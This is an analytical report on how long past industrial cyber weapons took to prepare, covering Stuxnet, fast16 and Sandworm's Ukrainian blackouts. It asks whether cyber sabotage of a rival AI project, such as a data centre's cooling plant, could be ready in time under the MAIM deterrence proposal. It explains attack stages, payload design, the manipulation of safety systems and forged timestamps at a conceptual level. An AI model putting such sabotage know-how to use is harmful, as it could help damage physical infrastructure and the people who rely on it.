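# How long it took to build industrial cyber weapons, from Stuxnet to Industroyer2, and whether sabotage of an AI project could be ready in time

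## What a lead time measures and how investigators reconstruct it

Industrial cyber weapons are programs that disrupt or damage physical equipment, such as centrifuges or power substations, through the computers that run it. Public investigations have described only a handful. The best known, Stuxnet, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Others cut the power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and one called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Their makers built each one for a single target or one narrow kind of equipment, which they needed to know in detail.

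How long an industrial cyber weapon takes to prepare now matters for AI policy too. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects with cyberattacks. That threat is weak if the project is likely to be finished before the weapon is. Past attacks are the best public evidence of how long the weapon would take. But a figure like "five years for Stuxnet" can mean several different things, so we first need to establish what period it covers and how investigators determine when that period began.

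### Industrial control systems, and why the attacker must know the plant

An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that runs physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes its basic unit, the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value and sends a command to an actuator (a valve, a breaker, a motor), which changes the process, and the loop starts again. Ordinary buildings use such loops for heating, ventilation and air conditioning, so the controls of a data centre's cooling plant are an industrial control system in this sense.

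Part of any attack on such a system serves only to get in. The part that causes the damage or disruption is the payload, and designing it draws on knowledge of the particular plant. Two plants may use the same make of controller but differ in which output opens which valve and what pressure is normal. An intruder who knows none of this can perhaps cause a stoppage, but reliable physical destruction requires manipulating the process in a designed way, which *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) rates as significantly harder than simple disruption. Stuxnet's oldest known version shows how specific the knowledge can be. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, reports that the code compared the labels and numbers of the devices around it with the layout of the centrifuge halls at Natanz before it did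 anything, so somebody had to know that layout to write the check.

Many dangerous processes also have a safety system, a separate controller that shuts the plant down when conditions become unsafe. NIST notes that it is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. An attacker who wants to break equipment has to understand the safety system too. NIST adds that predicting physical effects often takes both control-system experts and experts in the physical process. A team of good hackers may have only the control-system experts.

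### Where the time goes

Assante and Lee, who both had long careers in industrial security, divide an attack into two stages. The first is essentially espionage and the second is weapons development.

Espionage begins with researching the target, choosing a way in and setting up a foothold from which the attackers can copy files and send commands. They can sometimes skip these steps because the victim has left control equipment reachable from the internet, or because they already have the plant's details from a supplier whose network they broke into earlier. They then have to learn the process, and much of the information they need is on office networks, which are easier to reach than the controllers. According to Assante and Lee, investigators believe the Stuxnet attackers collected data over many years, until they knew the control system at least as well as the engineers on site.

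The attackers use that knowledge to build the payload. They normally work on their own machines from copied data, because only attackers who thought very little of the operators' abilities would experiment on the live system. The victim therefore sees none of this work. The attackers then test the payload on equipment configured like the target's, which they may have to buy. For these reasons, Assante and Lee expect a "significant lag" between espionage and attack. They also suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases of such equipment.

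An attack can fail if its developers know too little about the target or test too little. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who has studied the Ukrainian cases, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the 2016 attackers had a program capable of physically damaging power circuits, but it had no effect because they had missed a detail of how the target's control systems handled network addresses. The victims ended the outage in little more than an hour.

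The last stage is waiting for the order to attack, which may never come. The operators of Havex, a program Assante and Lee discuss, gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years. As of 2015 nobody had documented any step from that espionage towards an attack. Such access is worth keeping because a government can decide later whether to use it, and because the knowledge goes out of date slowly. NIST puts the life of industrial control equipment at 10 to 15 years and sometimes more, compared with three to five for ordinary office computing.

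### Four clocks for one attack

In everyday use, "lead time" covers all of this. Four narrower measures are more useful, and a hypothetical case shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a government decides in June 2019 it wants to be able to stop the cooling plant of a particular data centre abroad. In January 2020 its cyber unit registers an internet domain for the server that will control the operation. In September 2020 the unit gets into the operator's network, and for ten months it copies drawings and watches how the plant runs. Two programmers and two cooling engineers begin the payload in July 2021 and have a tested version in January 2022. It sits unused until January 2023, when the government orders the attack and the cooling stops. In February the government asks for the same thing at a second site, where the unit already has access and the controllers are the same make. The adapted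 payload is ready by April.

| Measure | Runs from | Runs to | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme time | earliest trace of the project | first use | 36 months |
| Intrusion time | first entry into the victim's network | the attack | 28 months |
| Build time | the point at which the attackers understand the target | a written and tested payload | 6 months |
| Adaptation time | the decision to refit an existing payload | a payload ready for the new target | 2 months |

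This weapon can accurately be said to have taken three years or six months, depending on which clock is used. The relevant figure for the next attacker depends on what it already has. For a state that is already inside the rival's network and has the plant's drawings, it is build time. For one that also has a payload for the same controllers, it is adaptation time. A state starting from nothing needs time for entry, learning and building together, which here comes to 24 months from the first trace to readiness. None of the four clocks measures that total directly.

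Published figures are mostly programme times or something close to them. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer measures an operation's speed from when the hackers start developing it until it ends. He gets 19 months for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine and 31 months for the 2016 blackout. The blackouts were a year apart, so both counts must start in about the same month, and the second includes all of the first operation. The 31 months are therefore not a measure of how long the second payload took to build.

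### What the evidence can date

Attackers do not publish their project plans, so investigators date these events from traces. Each kind of trace dates one event reasonably well but leaves the dates of the others uncertain.

The most tempting evidence is the compile timestamp, the date recorded in a program file when it is built, because a genuine one dates a step in the work itself, which almost nothing else does. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) observe in *Wave your false flags!*, a paper on deception by hacking groups, that attackers can easily alter these dates but that many samples still carry the originals. With enough related samples, an analyst can trace how a group's tools evolved and even infer its working hours. Some timestamps are forged, though, and MITRE's *Indicator Removal*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists a program called Gazer whose early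 versions had faked ones. Even a genuine timestamp dates only the build of that one file. Programmers rebuild a file whenever they change it, so the date on a recovered copy may fall at the end of the work and not show when the work began.

Domain registrations are harder to fake because an outside company records them. They show when somebody acquired a domain, but not why. The buyer may have wanted it for an older espionage operation and reused it later, or may have bought it only when the weapon was nearly done.

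Investigators can also use scanning services, to which anyone can upload a suspicious file. The largest is VirusTotal, whose *Information about files* distinguishes a file's creation date, which it warns malware makers can fake, from the date the service first received the file. The second date comes from the service's own clock, so the file certainly existed by then. But the file may have existed for years before, and the first upload may come from a victim, a researcher or conceivably the attackers themselves, so the date is a poor guide to first use.

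Stuxnet's oldest known version has all three kinds of trace. McDonald and colleagues found control-server domains registered in November 2005, a first upload in November 2007, and compile timestamps mostly from around 2001, which they considered unreliable. We can be confident from the upload that the program existed by the end of 2007. The domains are good evidence that the project was under way in 2005, but the 2001 timestamps are best ignored.

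Intrusion logs, the records that a victim's machines keep of logins, connections and new files, are the main basis for any intrusion time. They show only the earliest entry that survives, and companies delete old logs. The industrial side of a network is the worst place to look. Assante and Lee complain that operators there have little view of their own systems and that investigators find sparse evidence after a break-in. Intruders also tamper with the evidence, and the MITRE entry lists many programs that change the dates of files on a victim's machine. Most importantly, the logs don't cover work on the payload, which happens elsewhere. Investigators can sometimes set an upper limit on how long that work took. If the logs show when the attackers first copied the plant's engineering files, and the payload has a believable compile timestamp, then the build took at most the time between the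 two, provided the attackers had no other source for the same knowledge.

Indictments can give more detail, such as who did what and on which date, because prosecutors may draw on seized records and secret intelligence that security companies don't have. But an indictment's claims are accusations, and they often go untested at trial because the defendants live out of the court's reach. Prosecutors also choose evidence that supports the charges and that their intelligence services will let them publish. The number of defendants is at best a minimum for the size of the team.

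Only insiders know the most important facts: when the government made the decision, whether there was a deadline, how many people worked on the payload and how long it sat unused once finished. Their accounts usually reach the public anonymously, through journalists. Memory is unreliable over a decade, officials like to make programmes sound either masterly or restrained, and because of secrecy each insider probably knew only part of what happened. Even careful academic work tends to describe the attack from the victim's side. Maschmeyer interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and used leaked Russian emails and documents, which are unusually rich sources. But the interviewees were local security experts and witnesses, who knew what the attackers had done to Ukrainian networks and much less about how they had spent the months before the attack.

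So a date for one of these attacks is nearly always a judgement based on several weak indications. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade say much the same about the related problem of identifying the attacker, describing the accumulated indicators as "a series of intuitions" that ideally point the same way.

### From elapsed time to required time

Even if the dates are right, they measure how long an attack took, while a state planning sabotage wants to know how long it would have to take. Using the first to estimate the second introduces some errors that make the estimate too long and others that make it too short.

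Counting from the earliest known trace understates how long a project took. In the invented case, the government made its decision seven months before anyone registered a domain, and outside investigators would never see those months. New finds tend to push the starting date back. Assante and Lee were still citing a 2011 analysis that gave 2006 and 2007 as the earliest estimates for Stuxnet after McDonald and colleagues had traced its domains to 2005. Reused code can make a project look older than it is, because an old date on a shared component may belong to the toolkit rather than the project.

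The time elapsed, on the other hand, overstates the time required, and probably by more. The attackers may have had no deadline, moved slowly to avoid discovery, or worked on other targets in between. They may also have finished early and waited, as in the invented case, where a third of the programme time was idle. Maschmeyer, citing McDonald and colleagues, writes that forensic evidence indicates five years of development for Stuxnet. But five years is roughly the time from the first domain registration to the worm's public discovery in 2010, and a working version was already in circulation in 2007. Development continued after that, so the figure is not exactly wrong, but it is a poor measure of how soon the attackers could have struck.

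The time an attack requires depends on the attacker's goals and experience. Maschmeyer's main thesis is that speed, intensity of effect and control trade off against one another. An attacker who hurries has less time for reconnaissance and development, and so gets a weaker or less predictable result. A state that must be confident of disabling a facility on a given day needs longer than one that would settle for a fair chance of disrupting it. A group with ten years of practice on power grids also starts with knowledge that no timeline of its latest attack will include, so a newcomer who planned from that timeline would underestimate the time needed.

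All of this is calendar time. Planners count the labour that went into a weapon separately, in person-months (one person working for one month). The invented payload took four people six months, or 24 person-months. Investigators can learn very little about labour from forensic traces. McDonald and colleagues could tell that Stuxnet drew on two code bases different enough to suggest separate groups of programmers, but not how many people were in each group. The distinction between time and labour matters because a state in a hurry can hire more people, which shortens some stages much more than others. Forty programmers may finish a payload sooner than four, but they will wait just as long for test equipment to arrive, or for summer to show them how the plant behaves in the heat.

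Finally, all of these estimates come from attacks that somebody discovered. Even for Stuxnet, the most closely studied of these weapons, McDonald and colleagues write that more versions are known to exist but that nobody has recovered them. The estimates leave out projects that a government cancelled, finished payloads that have not yet been used, and any sabotage that the victim took for an accident. Including abandoned projects would presumably make preparation look slower and less certain, while including quick attacks that passed for equipment failure would make it look faster. It isn't clear which group is larger. Too few attacks are known well enough to date for an average to mean much, so the cases are more informative one at a time.

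## Stuxnet, 2005 to 2010

Stuxnet is the best documented of these weapons. Security companies have recovered four versions of it, and people close to the operation have talked to journalists. Based on this evidence, its programme time was about two years, less than half the figure usually cited.

### From the first domain to the discovery

The four control-server domains that McDonald and colleagues traced date from 3 November 2005. All showed the same page for an invented advertising agency called Media Suffix. The oldest known version of Stuxnet, 0.5, was uploaded on 15 November 2007. The next known version, 1.001, has a compile timestamp of 22 June 2009. That date is believable because Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) mentions a sample from the same month in its archive. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found Stuxnet in June 2010. The news spread a few weeks later,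 and a 2013 Symantec post gives July as the month of discovery.

Kim Zetter, author of an earlier book on Stuxnet, gives more dates in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, May 2026). By her account, the United States ran a sabotage test in early 2006 and showed the results to President Bush, who then authorised the operation. She writes that the developers updated their code that May and that a Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007. She cites no source for any of this, although the installation date falls within weeks of the upload.

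| Date | Event | Full months since first trace | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Registration of the control domains | 0 | Registration record |
| Early 2006 | Sabotage test in the United States | 2–4 | Press account, no source named |
| May 2006 | Update to the code | 5–6 | Press account, no source named |
| Autumn 2007 | Installation in Iran | 22–24 | Press account, no source named |
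| 15 November 2007 | Upload of version 0.5 | 24 | The scanning service's own clock |
| 22 June 2009 | Build of version 1.001 | 43 | Compile timestamp and archived sample |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges | 48–50 | UN inspection reports; cause inferred |
| 1 March 2010 | Build of version 1.100 | 51 | Compile timestamp |
| 14 April 2010 | Build of version 1.101 | 53 | Compile timestamp |
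| June 2010 | Discovery | 55 | Antivirus company |

The last row, rounded up, is the familiar "five years", and 31 of those months came after a working version had left the developers' hands. Programme time is about 24 months, assuming Stuxnet had reached its target by the time of the upload, which it had if the story of the Dutch mole is true. Counting instead to the first damage that outsiders can see gives a little over four years.

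The starting date is less certain than the others. If the 2006 test took place, the project was probably under way by the middle of 2005, because demonstrating sabotage to a president a few months after registering a domain would have required earlier work. In early August 2005, Iran announced that it was ending a suspension of its nuclear work and would enrich uranium at Natanz, which would have been an obvious reason to start the project.

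### What the attackers had to know about Natanz

An enrichment plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge separates very little, so Natanz connected 164 of them in a cascade of 15 stages, with gas passing from each stage to the next. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old design that broke often. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) suggests that Iran accepted the constant breakages because it could make centrifuges faster than they failed. Langner is a German control-system security specialist who began analyzing Stuxnet in 2010. A protection system kept the plant running by closing valves around any centrifuge in trouble and releasing gas through other valves when the pressure rose.

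Version 0.5 used that protection system against the plant. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but couldn't get out, while the operators saw a recording of normal readings. The attack aimed for about five times the normal pressure. That would bring the gas close to solidifying on the spinning rotor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*.

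The attackers could not have learned how to do this from a supplier's manual. Langner finds the monitoring software amateurish enough to be Iran's own work, and he speculates that Iranian engineers designed the fine pressure control between 2003 and 2006. The attackers had to know which valves and sensors existed, how the protection system would react when pressure rose, and how much stress a rotor could take. If Langner has read the code correctly, they also interfered with the calibration of the pressure sensors. He thinks the attack was so intricate that a small oversight, or a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade, would have made it ineffective.

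The later versions needed inside knowledge too. They attacked frequency converters, the devices that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite unnamed officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who said the agency did not know which converters the plant used, even though its inspectors visited regularly. One of the speeds in the code was also the exact nominal speed of an IR-1 centrifuge, 1,064 turns per second, which Albright's institute had heard from a government official in 2008.

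It is unclear how the attackers got all this. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that an insider stole the design documents or that an early version of Stuxnet collected them. Langner's firm, The Langner Group, concluded in an early analysis of the code that the people who wrote the payloads had the plant's original control program in front of them. It also thought that they came from engineering and materials science, and that hacking skills would not have helped them write the payloads.

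Some of the 24 months must also have been spent waiting for Iran to build the target, a delay that had little to do with the attackers' abilities. The plant was not in production in November 2005. Iran resumed work at the cascades in 2006, and version 0.5 would act only after at least one cascade had run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for 297. Its checks on the plant's layout also accepted labels for a hall, A28, that Iran was still filling with centrifuges in late 2009.

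The attackers may even have finished well before the plant did. McDonald and colleagues found that each generation of the program carried a date on which it would stop spreading. The date was 4 July 2009 for version 0.5 and 24 June 2012 for the 1.x versions, three years and two days after the build of 1.001. If the developers set version 0.5 to stop after three years as well, they built this copy around July 2006, shortly after the update that Zero Day places in May. This is a guess from a single comparison, but if it is right, the valve attack was ready about eight months after the domain registration and then went unused for more than a year.

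### From valves to speeds

By June 2009 the attackers had version 1.001, which took over the drive system instead of the valves. It ran the rotors about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them nearly to a stop and brought them back up to speed. Rotors can break as they pass through certain speeds that make them vibrate. The old valve code was still in the program, but it was incomplete and no longer ran.

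The reason they changed is unknown. McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that version 0.5 had not fully met its goals. Langner says that version 0.5 may have achieved nothing, that it may have broken centrifuges outright when it was only supposed to wear them down, or that somebody may have wanted to try something new.

Langner rates the second payload as simpler than the first by about an order of magnitude. It ran on a smaller controller and didn't need to play back false readings, because rotor speed is normally constant and the operators' screens kept showing the last value. But the delivery code had grown a great deal. Version 0.5 spread only inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Its successor could also copy itself across office networks by exploiting flaws in Windows. He infers from this that the attackers had lost their direct route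 to the people who carried the program into the plant, so much of the work between the two versions probably went into regaining access.

The adaptation time is uncertain. Nineteen months passed between the upload of 0.5 and the build of 1.001. If the attackers chose the new method after seeing the old one in operation, they are very unlikely to have decided before early 2008, because the program waited about a month before acting and any results would have taken longer to show. That leaves at most 17 months. Langner dates the decision to 2009, which leaves less than six. A range of six to 17 months seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely if Symantec's short estimate of the programming time is about right.

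That upper limit may be too low, because a second team could have started on the speed attack while the first was still working on the valve attack. Stuxnet's two code bases correspond roughly to the two generations, and The Langner Group saw a similar split between the two payloads. If the work overlapped, the speed attack took longer to develop than the gap suggests. That would still be encouraging for a government in a hurry, since it would mean the two methods could be developed in parallel.

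Smaller changes took less time. The attackers needed eight months to get from version 1.001 to version 1.100, which added ways of spreading, and about six more weeks to reach 1.101.

### Five to ten people for six months

In 2010 Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people had developed Stuxnet in six months. This is compatible with a project that began in 2005, because the two figures measure different things.

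Symantec did not know about version 0.5 when it made the estimate. Its analysts were judging the versions of 2009 and 2010, so their six-month estimate applies to the second weapon, whose developers could draw on everything they had learned from the first. The *Stuxnet Dossier* describes a sequence in which the attackers first obtain the plant's design documents and then write and test the code. The six months seem to cover only the build time, meaning the writing and testing, and amount to 30 to 60 person-months. Schneier on Security, the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier, passed on a similar estimate of eight to ten people for six months, plus a laboratory.

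Symantec acknowledged that its estimate left out quality assurance, management, the upkeep of the control servers and the people who set up test systems to mirror the target. In its analysis of version 0.5, published three years later, the company judged that the older version had needed a "similar level of skill and effort". Two builds of six months each would account for 12 of the 43 months between the first domain and version 1.001, leaving 31 months for learning about the plant, testing, getting the program inside, watching what it did, and waiting.

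The Langner Group looked instead at how many kinds of expertise the control-system code required. It distinguished three groups of developers. One worked out how to get foreign code onto Siemens controllers, and the other two each wrote a payload. At two people per group, that makes at least six specialists, each with years of experience in a narrow field, plus the Windows programmers. This minimum rests on the firm's impression of coding styles, so it is weak evidence of the actual head count. But the need for such specialists explains why a government couldn't have staffed the project with ordinary hackers.

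#### The copy of the plant

The test plant was probably the largest item missing from Symantec's estimate. Langner argues in his 2013 paper that the weapon was too complex to work without thorough testing, and that the tests must have used a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride. Empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. Such tests required the centrifuges, the gas and a licence to handle both, so in practice only a few governments could run them.

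Langner's argument that a test plant existed is persuasive, but it is an inference, and his own firm had earlier thought otherwise. Its first analysis supposed that the attackers' tests had been "fairly basic" and that they had to rely on skill to get it right first time. In June 2012, before Langner made his later argument, David Sanger of the *New York Times* published an account of the operation, including its tests on centrifuges, based on unnamed officials. Langner puts their number at five to ten. The early-2006 test in Zetter's article also lacks a named source. The claim therefore rests on engineering logic and on anonymous officials, and the two are not wholly independent, because Langner knew Sanger's account when he wrote. It is still very likely true, because otherwise the attackers sent an untested program to manipulate fragile equipment they had never run.

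#### Agents and cost

The story of the Dutch mole is less well supported than that of the test plant, although the code is consistent with it. Langner notes that somebody had to install the early version on an engineer's computer by hand or pass it along in an infected project file. There is direct evidence of the route the later versions took, because the program kept a record of each machine it infected. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reports that Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five Iranian organisations, which the attackers hit between June 2009 and May 2010. Langner believes the attackers were after contractors, who would unknowingly carry the program into Natanz on their laptops.

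Insider stories about Stuxnet need to be checked against the code. In one popular version, a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz in 2010 when an engineer connected his laptop to an infected controller. Langner points out that this is technically impossible, because an infected controller held only the payload, which could not infect a laptop.

The record is thinnest on cost. Schneier calls Stuxnet expensive without giving a figure, while Langner calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" next to conventional ones. Both can be right. Sixty person-months of programming is a trivial expense for a defence ministry. A secret enrichment cascade and the agents to support it are a significant expense, but may still cost less than an air raid.

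### Damage and delay

Nobody has established what, if anything, version 0.5 did to the plant. The evidence for damage concerns the later versions and comes mainly from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports, which Albright and colleagues reviewed in December 2010.

They concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The trouble was mostly in one hall, A26. In June 2009, the month of the 1.001 build, 12 of its 18 cascades were enriching uranium and the other six were running empty. By November only six were enriching. Between then and late January the hall had a major failure, and inspectors found 11 cascades disconnected. IR-1 centrifuges often broke, but officials put the normal rate at up to ten percent a year, which is a little over 200 in three months for a plant with 8,692 installed.

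The timing of the centrifuge failure fits a Stuxnet attack well. Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", and President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The failure came before the March and April 2010 builds, so if Stuxnet caused it, version 1.001 did the damage, within about seven months of its completion.

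However, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed together, although it would be odd for them to run for so long first. The institute could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted. The neighbouring hall, A24, showed no widespread damage, perhaps because Iran quickly replaced what broke or because the equipment was different.

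The evidence that any of this delayed Iran is much weaker. Output of enriched uranium rose significantly in the same quarter that the centrifuges failed, and it stayed at the higher level for months. Albright and colleagues give two reasons why that rise could hide some harm. The plant was producing far less than its design allowed, so output might have been even higher without the sabotage. After February 2010, Iran also had to feed in proportionally more gas to make the same amount of enriched uranium. In August, six cascades in A26 were still out of action.

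Langner estimates the setback at two years, but his paper doesn't show how he got that figure, and it is hard to reconcile with rising production. He argues that destroying all of Iran's running centrifuges at once would have revealed the sabotage and delayed Iran no longer than slow attrition did. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. He thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage low, to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

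That interpretation is plausible given how closely version 0.5 monitored the equipment to avoid a catastrophe, but it is compatible with almost any result, including very little damage. On the public evidence, Iran probably lost around a tenth of its installed centrifuges, for which it had spares, and the delay could be anywhere from negligible to two years. After four years of work, one of the most capable teams in the world had at best slowed the programme.

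### fast16

For more than a decade, the domains registered in November 2005 provided the earliest firm date for this kind of sabotage. In April 2026, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) disclosed a program that appears to be slightly older. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who co-wrote the paper on false flags, had found the sample in 2019. According to Zero Day, he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, tried for years to work out its purpose and succeeded only when they used AI to help.

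Fast16 tampered with engineering software rather than industrial controllers. It waited for certain programs that perform high-precision calculations and altered their results by small, systematic amounts. It also spread to other computers at the same site, so that an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer. SentinelOne narrowed the targeted software to three candidates, one of them LS-DYNA, a commercial program for simulating crashes and explosions. The following month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and added a similar program, AUTODYN. It also found that the tampering began only when a simulation involved high explosives and the density of the material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only in an imploding bomb. David Albright told Zero Day that Iran's weapons effort was the most likely target, though he couldn't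 rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

The date of fast16 is somewhat uncertain because it depends on compile timestamps. Those of the three main components are 6 June, 19 July and 30 August 2005. Fast16 also disguised itself by copying the dates of ordinary Windows files on the victim's machine, so its makers were willing to falsify file dates, if not necessarily compile timestamps. But the three timestamps are consistent with one another and with the software of the time, since the program was written for Windows 2000 and XP and its central component cannot run on Windows 7 or later. Fast16 must have existed by April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. The leak included a list of instructions for the agency's hackers on what to do if they found other people's programs on a machine. The instruction for fast16 was that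 there was nothing to see and they should carry on, which suggests that the agency or an ally had made it.

The last component of fast16 dates from about nine weeks before Stuxnet's domains were registered, and Symantec puts the gap between fast16 and Stuxnet's first activity at around two years. SentinelOne says that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but it makes the common mistake of dating Stuxnet from its discovery. Zero Day treats the two as parallel parts of a single campaign against Iran, which seems the better reading if the United States or Israel was behind both. No evidence yet shows that the same people wrote them.

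A target made entirely of software is also easier to rehearse against. Symantec's analysts tested fast16's tampering on a simulation two decades later. The original developers could presumably have done the same without a cascade or uranium, using a copy of the program and the help of a physicist who understood bomb design. SentinelOne sees fast16 as a forerunner of attacks on very expensive computing work, and in that respect it is a closer precedent than Stuxnet for sabotaging an AI project. Nobody knows how well fast16 worked. Albright thinks it could have been very disruptive, while Symantec points out that experts might have noticed inconsistencies in the results.

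The number of software versions that fast16 could handle is the most informative detail about lead times. The recovered copy, timestamped August 2005, contains separate tampering rules for up to ten builds of the two simulation programs. At least once, the developers seem to have added an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the victims had gone back to it when their results looked wrong. Symantec infers from this that the operation tracked its targets' software for years. If the timestamps are genuine, those years came before August 2005. Work of this kind would then have begun around 2003 or earlier, and the 24 months for Stuxnet would be how long it took a government that already had practice.

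## BlackEnergy, Industroyer and the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

The next industrial attacks documented in similar depth came from a different government and hit a more ordinary target than Natanz. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity in parts of western Ukraine, and the same hackers caused a blackout in Kyiv almost exactly a year later. Security researchers call the group Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian officers identifies it as Military Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

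The two attacks are worth comparing because the same group attacked the same kind of system with different methods. In 2015 people opened the circuit breakers by hand through the power companies' own software, while in 2016 a program called Industroyer opened them. Maschmeyer counts 19 months for the first attack and 31 for the second, but these periods overlap, so the year between the attacks is not the extra time it took to write such a program.

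### The blackout of 23 December 2015

Sandworm's operators attacked three regional distribution companies, which take power from the high-voltage grid and deliver it to homes and businesses. In mid-afternoon, they disconnected about 30 of the companies' substations, where transformers and breakers pass power on to local lines. Maschmeyer says the outage affected 230,000 people and lasted six hours. US prosecutors count more than 225,000 customers. A customer is usually a household or a firm, so the true number of people may have been higher than either figure. The attack was still small by national standards, affecting less than one percent of the population and depriving Ukraine of about 0.015 percent of a day's electricity.

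The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They flooded the companies' telephone support lines with calls, and 90 minutes after the breakers opened they began using a program called KillDisk to erase the data on the companies' computers. Employees got around this by switching to manual control.

Sandworm's hackers cut the power by operating the substation controls remotely, and used malware to get in and to delay the repairs. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, cites the industrial-security company Dragos for the same conclusion. The hackers emailed Office documents containing a program called BlackEnergy, which they used to get into the office networks and steal passwords. With the passwords, they logged in to the control networks, from which dispatchers watch and operate the substations. They then used the same functions as the dispatchers.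 Security specialists call this living off the land, which means attacking with the software and functions already present in the victim's system.

Neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk was built for this one target. Sandworm had already used BlackEnergy in 2014 in a wide campaign against industrial sites in the United States and Europe, according to *Modular ICS Malware* (2017), a report from E-ISAC, the information-sharing centre of the North American electricity industry. Sandworm also used KillDisk to erase a finance ministry's files a year after the 2015 blackout. The part specific to this target was knowing which passwords opened which systems, how the dispatchers' software worked and which breakers to open. Almost all the work was in gaining access and learning these things. There was hardly any payload to write, so the build time may have been close to zero.

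Sandworm also chose suitable victims. E-ISAC points out that all three companies had enough automation for an attacker to disconnect their substations remotely. But they were not so automated that their staff had forgotten how to run the equipment by hand, so the outage lasted only hours.

### Nineteen months, or about seven

Maschmeyer counts the preparation time from 12 May 2014, the day after a separatist referendum in the Donbas region, when Sandworm used a hijacked server at a Portuguese university to email employees of the energy companies. The emails contained general information about Ukraine's railways, which had little to do with the recipients' work, but someone opened the attachment. He estimates that the hackers took five months to reach the software connected to the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate the equipment.

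Only the two ends of this chronology have firm dates. The five-month step is based on two reports that security companies published in October 2014. One disclosed that Sandworm was attacking energy providers through a previously unknown flaw in Windows. The other showed that the group had also found a flaw in software that provides the screens operators use to run industrial equipment. So by October 2014 Sandworm could attack this type of software and was interested in energy companies, but the reports don't show that it was inside the control networks of these three. The fourteen months are the time from then until the blackout. They are an upper limit on the time spent learning, because they may include weeks that the group spent on other victims or waiting for orders.

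The U.S. Department of Justice dates the start of preparations much later. According to the indictment, they "commenced in and around late spring 2015", about seven months before the blackout, when the hackers sent malicious emails to the three companies' IT staff and system administrators and so got into their networks. In March 2016, a joint team from E-ISAC and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had put the start of the attackers' reconnaissance roughly six months before the blackout, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*.

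Both counts could be right. Sandworm may have got into some of these companies during its espionage of 2014, lost the access or made little use of it, and come back in the spring of 2015 intending to attack. Maschmeyer's 19 months would then measure programme time, and the prosecutors' seven months would be closer to intrusion time. Seven months seems the better guide to how long the attack took a group that already knew how to break into energy companies. Confidence in this is only moderate, because the indictment does not give the evidence for its date, and if the 2014 access did last, the intrusion time was 19 months.

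The decision to attack may have come later still. In November 2015 saboteurs destroyed the power lines linking the Ukrainian mainland to Crimea, which Russia had seized the year before. Some analysts see the blackout as retaliation. Maschmeyer calls this plausible but finds no conclusive evidence. If so, the GRU needed only about a month from the provocation to the blackout, because its hackers were already inside the power companies' networks. Keeping them there was risky. All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, and the attack went ahead only because none of them acted on it.

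### What Industroyer automated

The 2016 victim was Ukrenergo, which runs the national high-voltage grid. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December, one of its substations near Kyiv lost power, taking 202.9 megawatts off the grid. Ukrenergo's staff had learned from the previous year, so they switched quickly to manual control and restored everything within 75 minutes. Maschmeyer estimates very roughly that 202.9 megawatts would supply 600,000 Ukrainian households, so this outage may briefly have been larger than the first. But most people were asleep, and the Ukrainian media barely noticed it.

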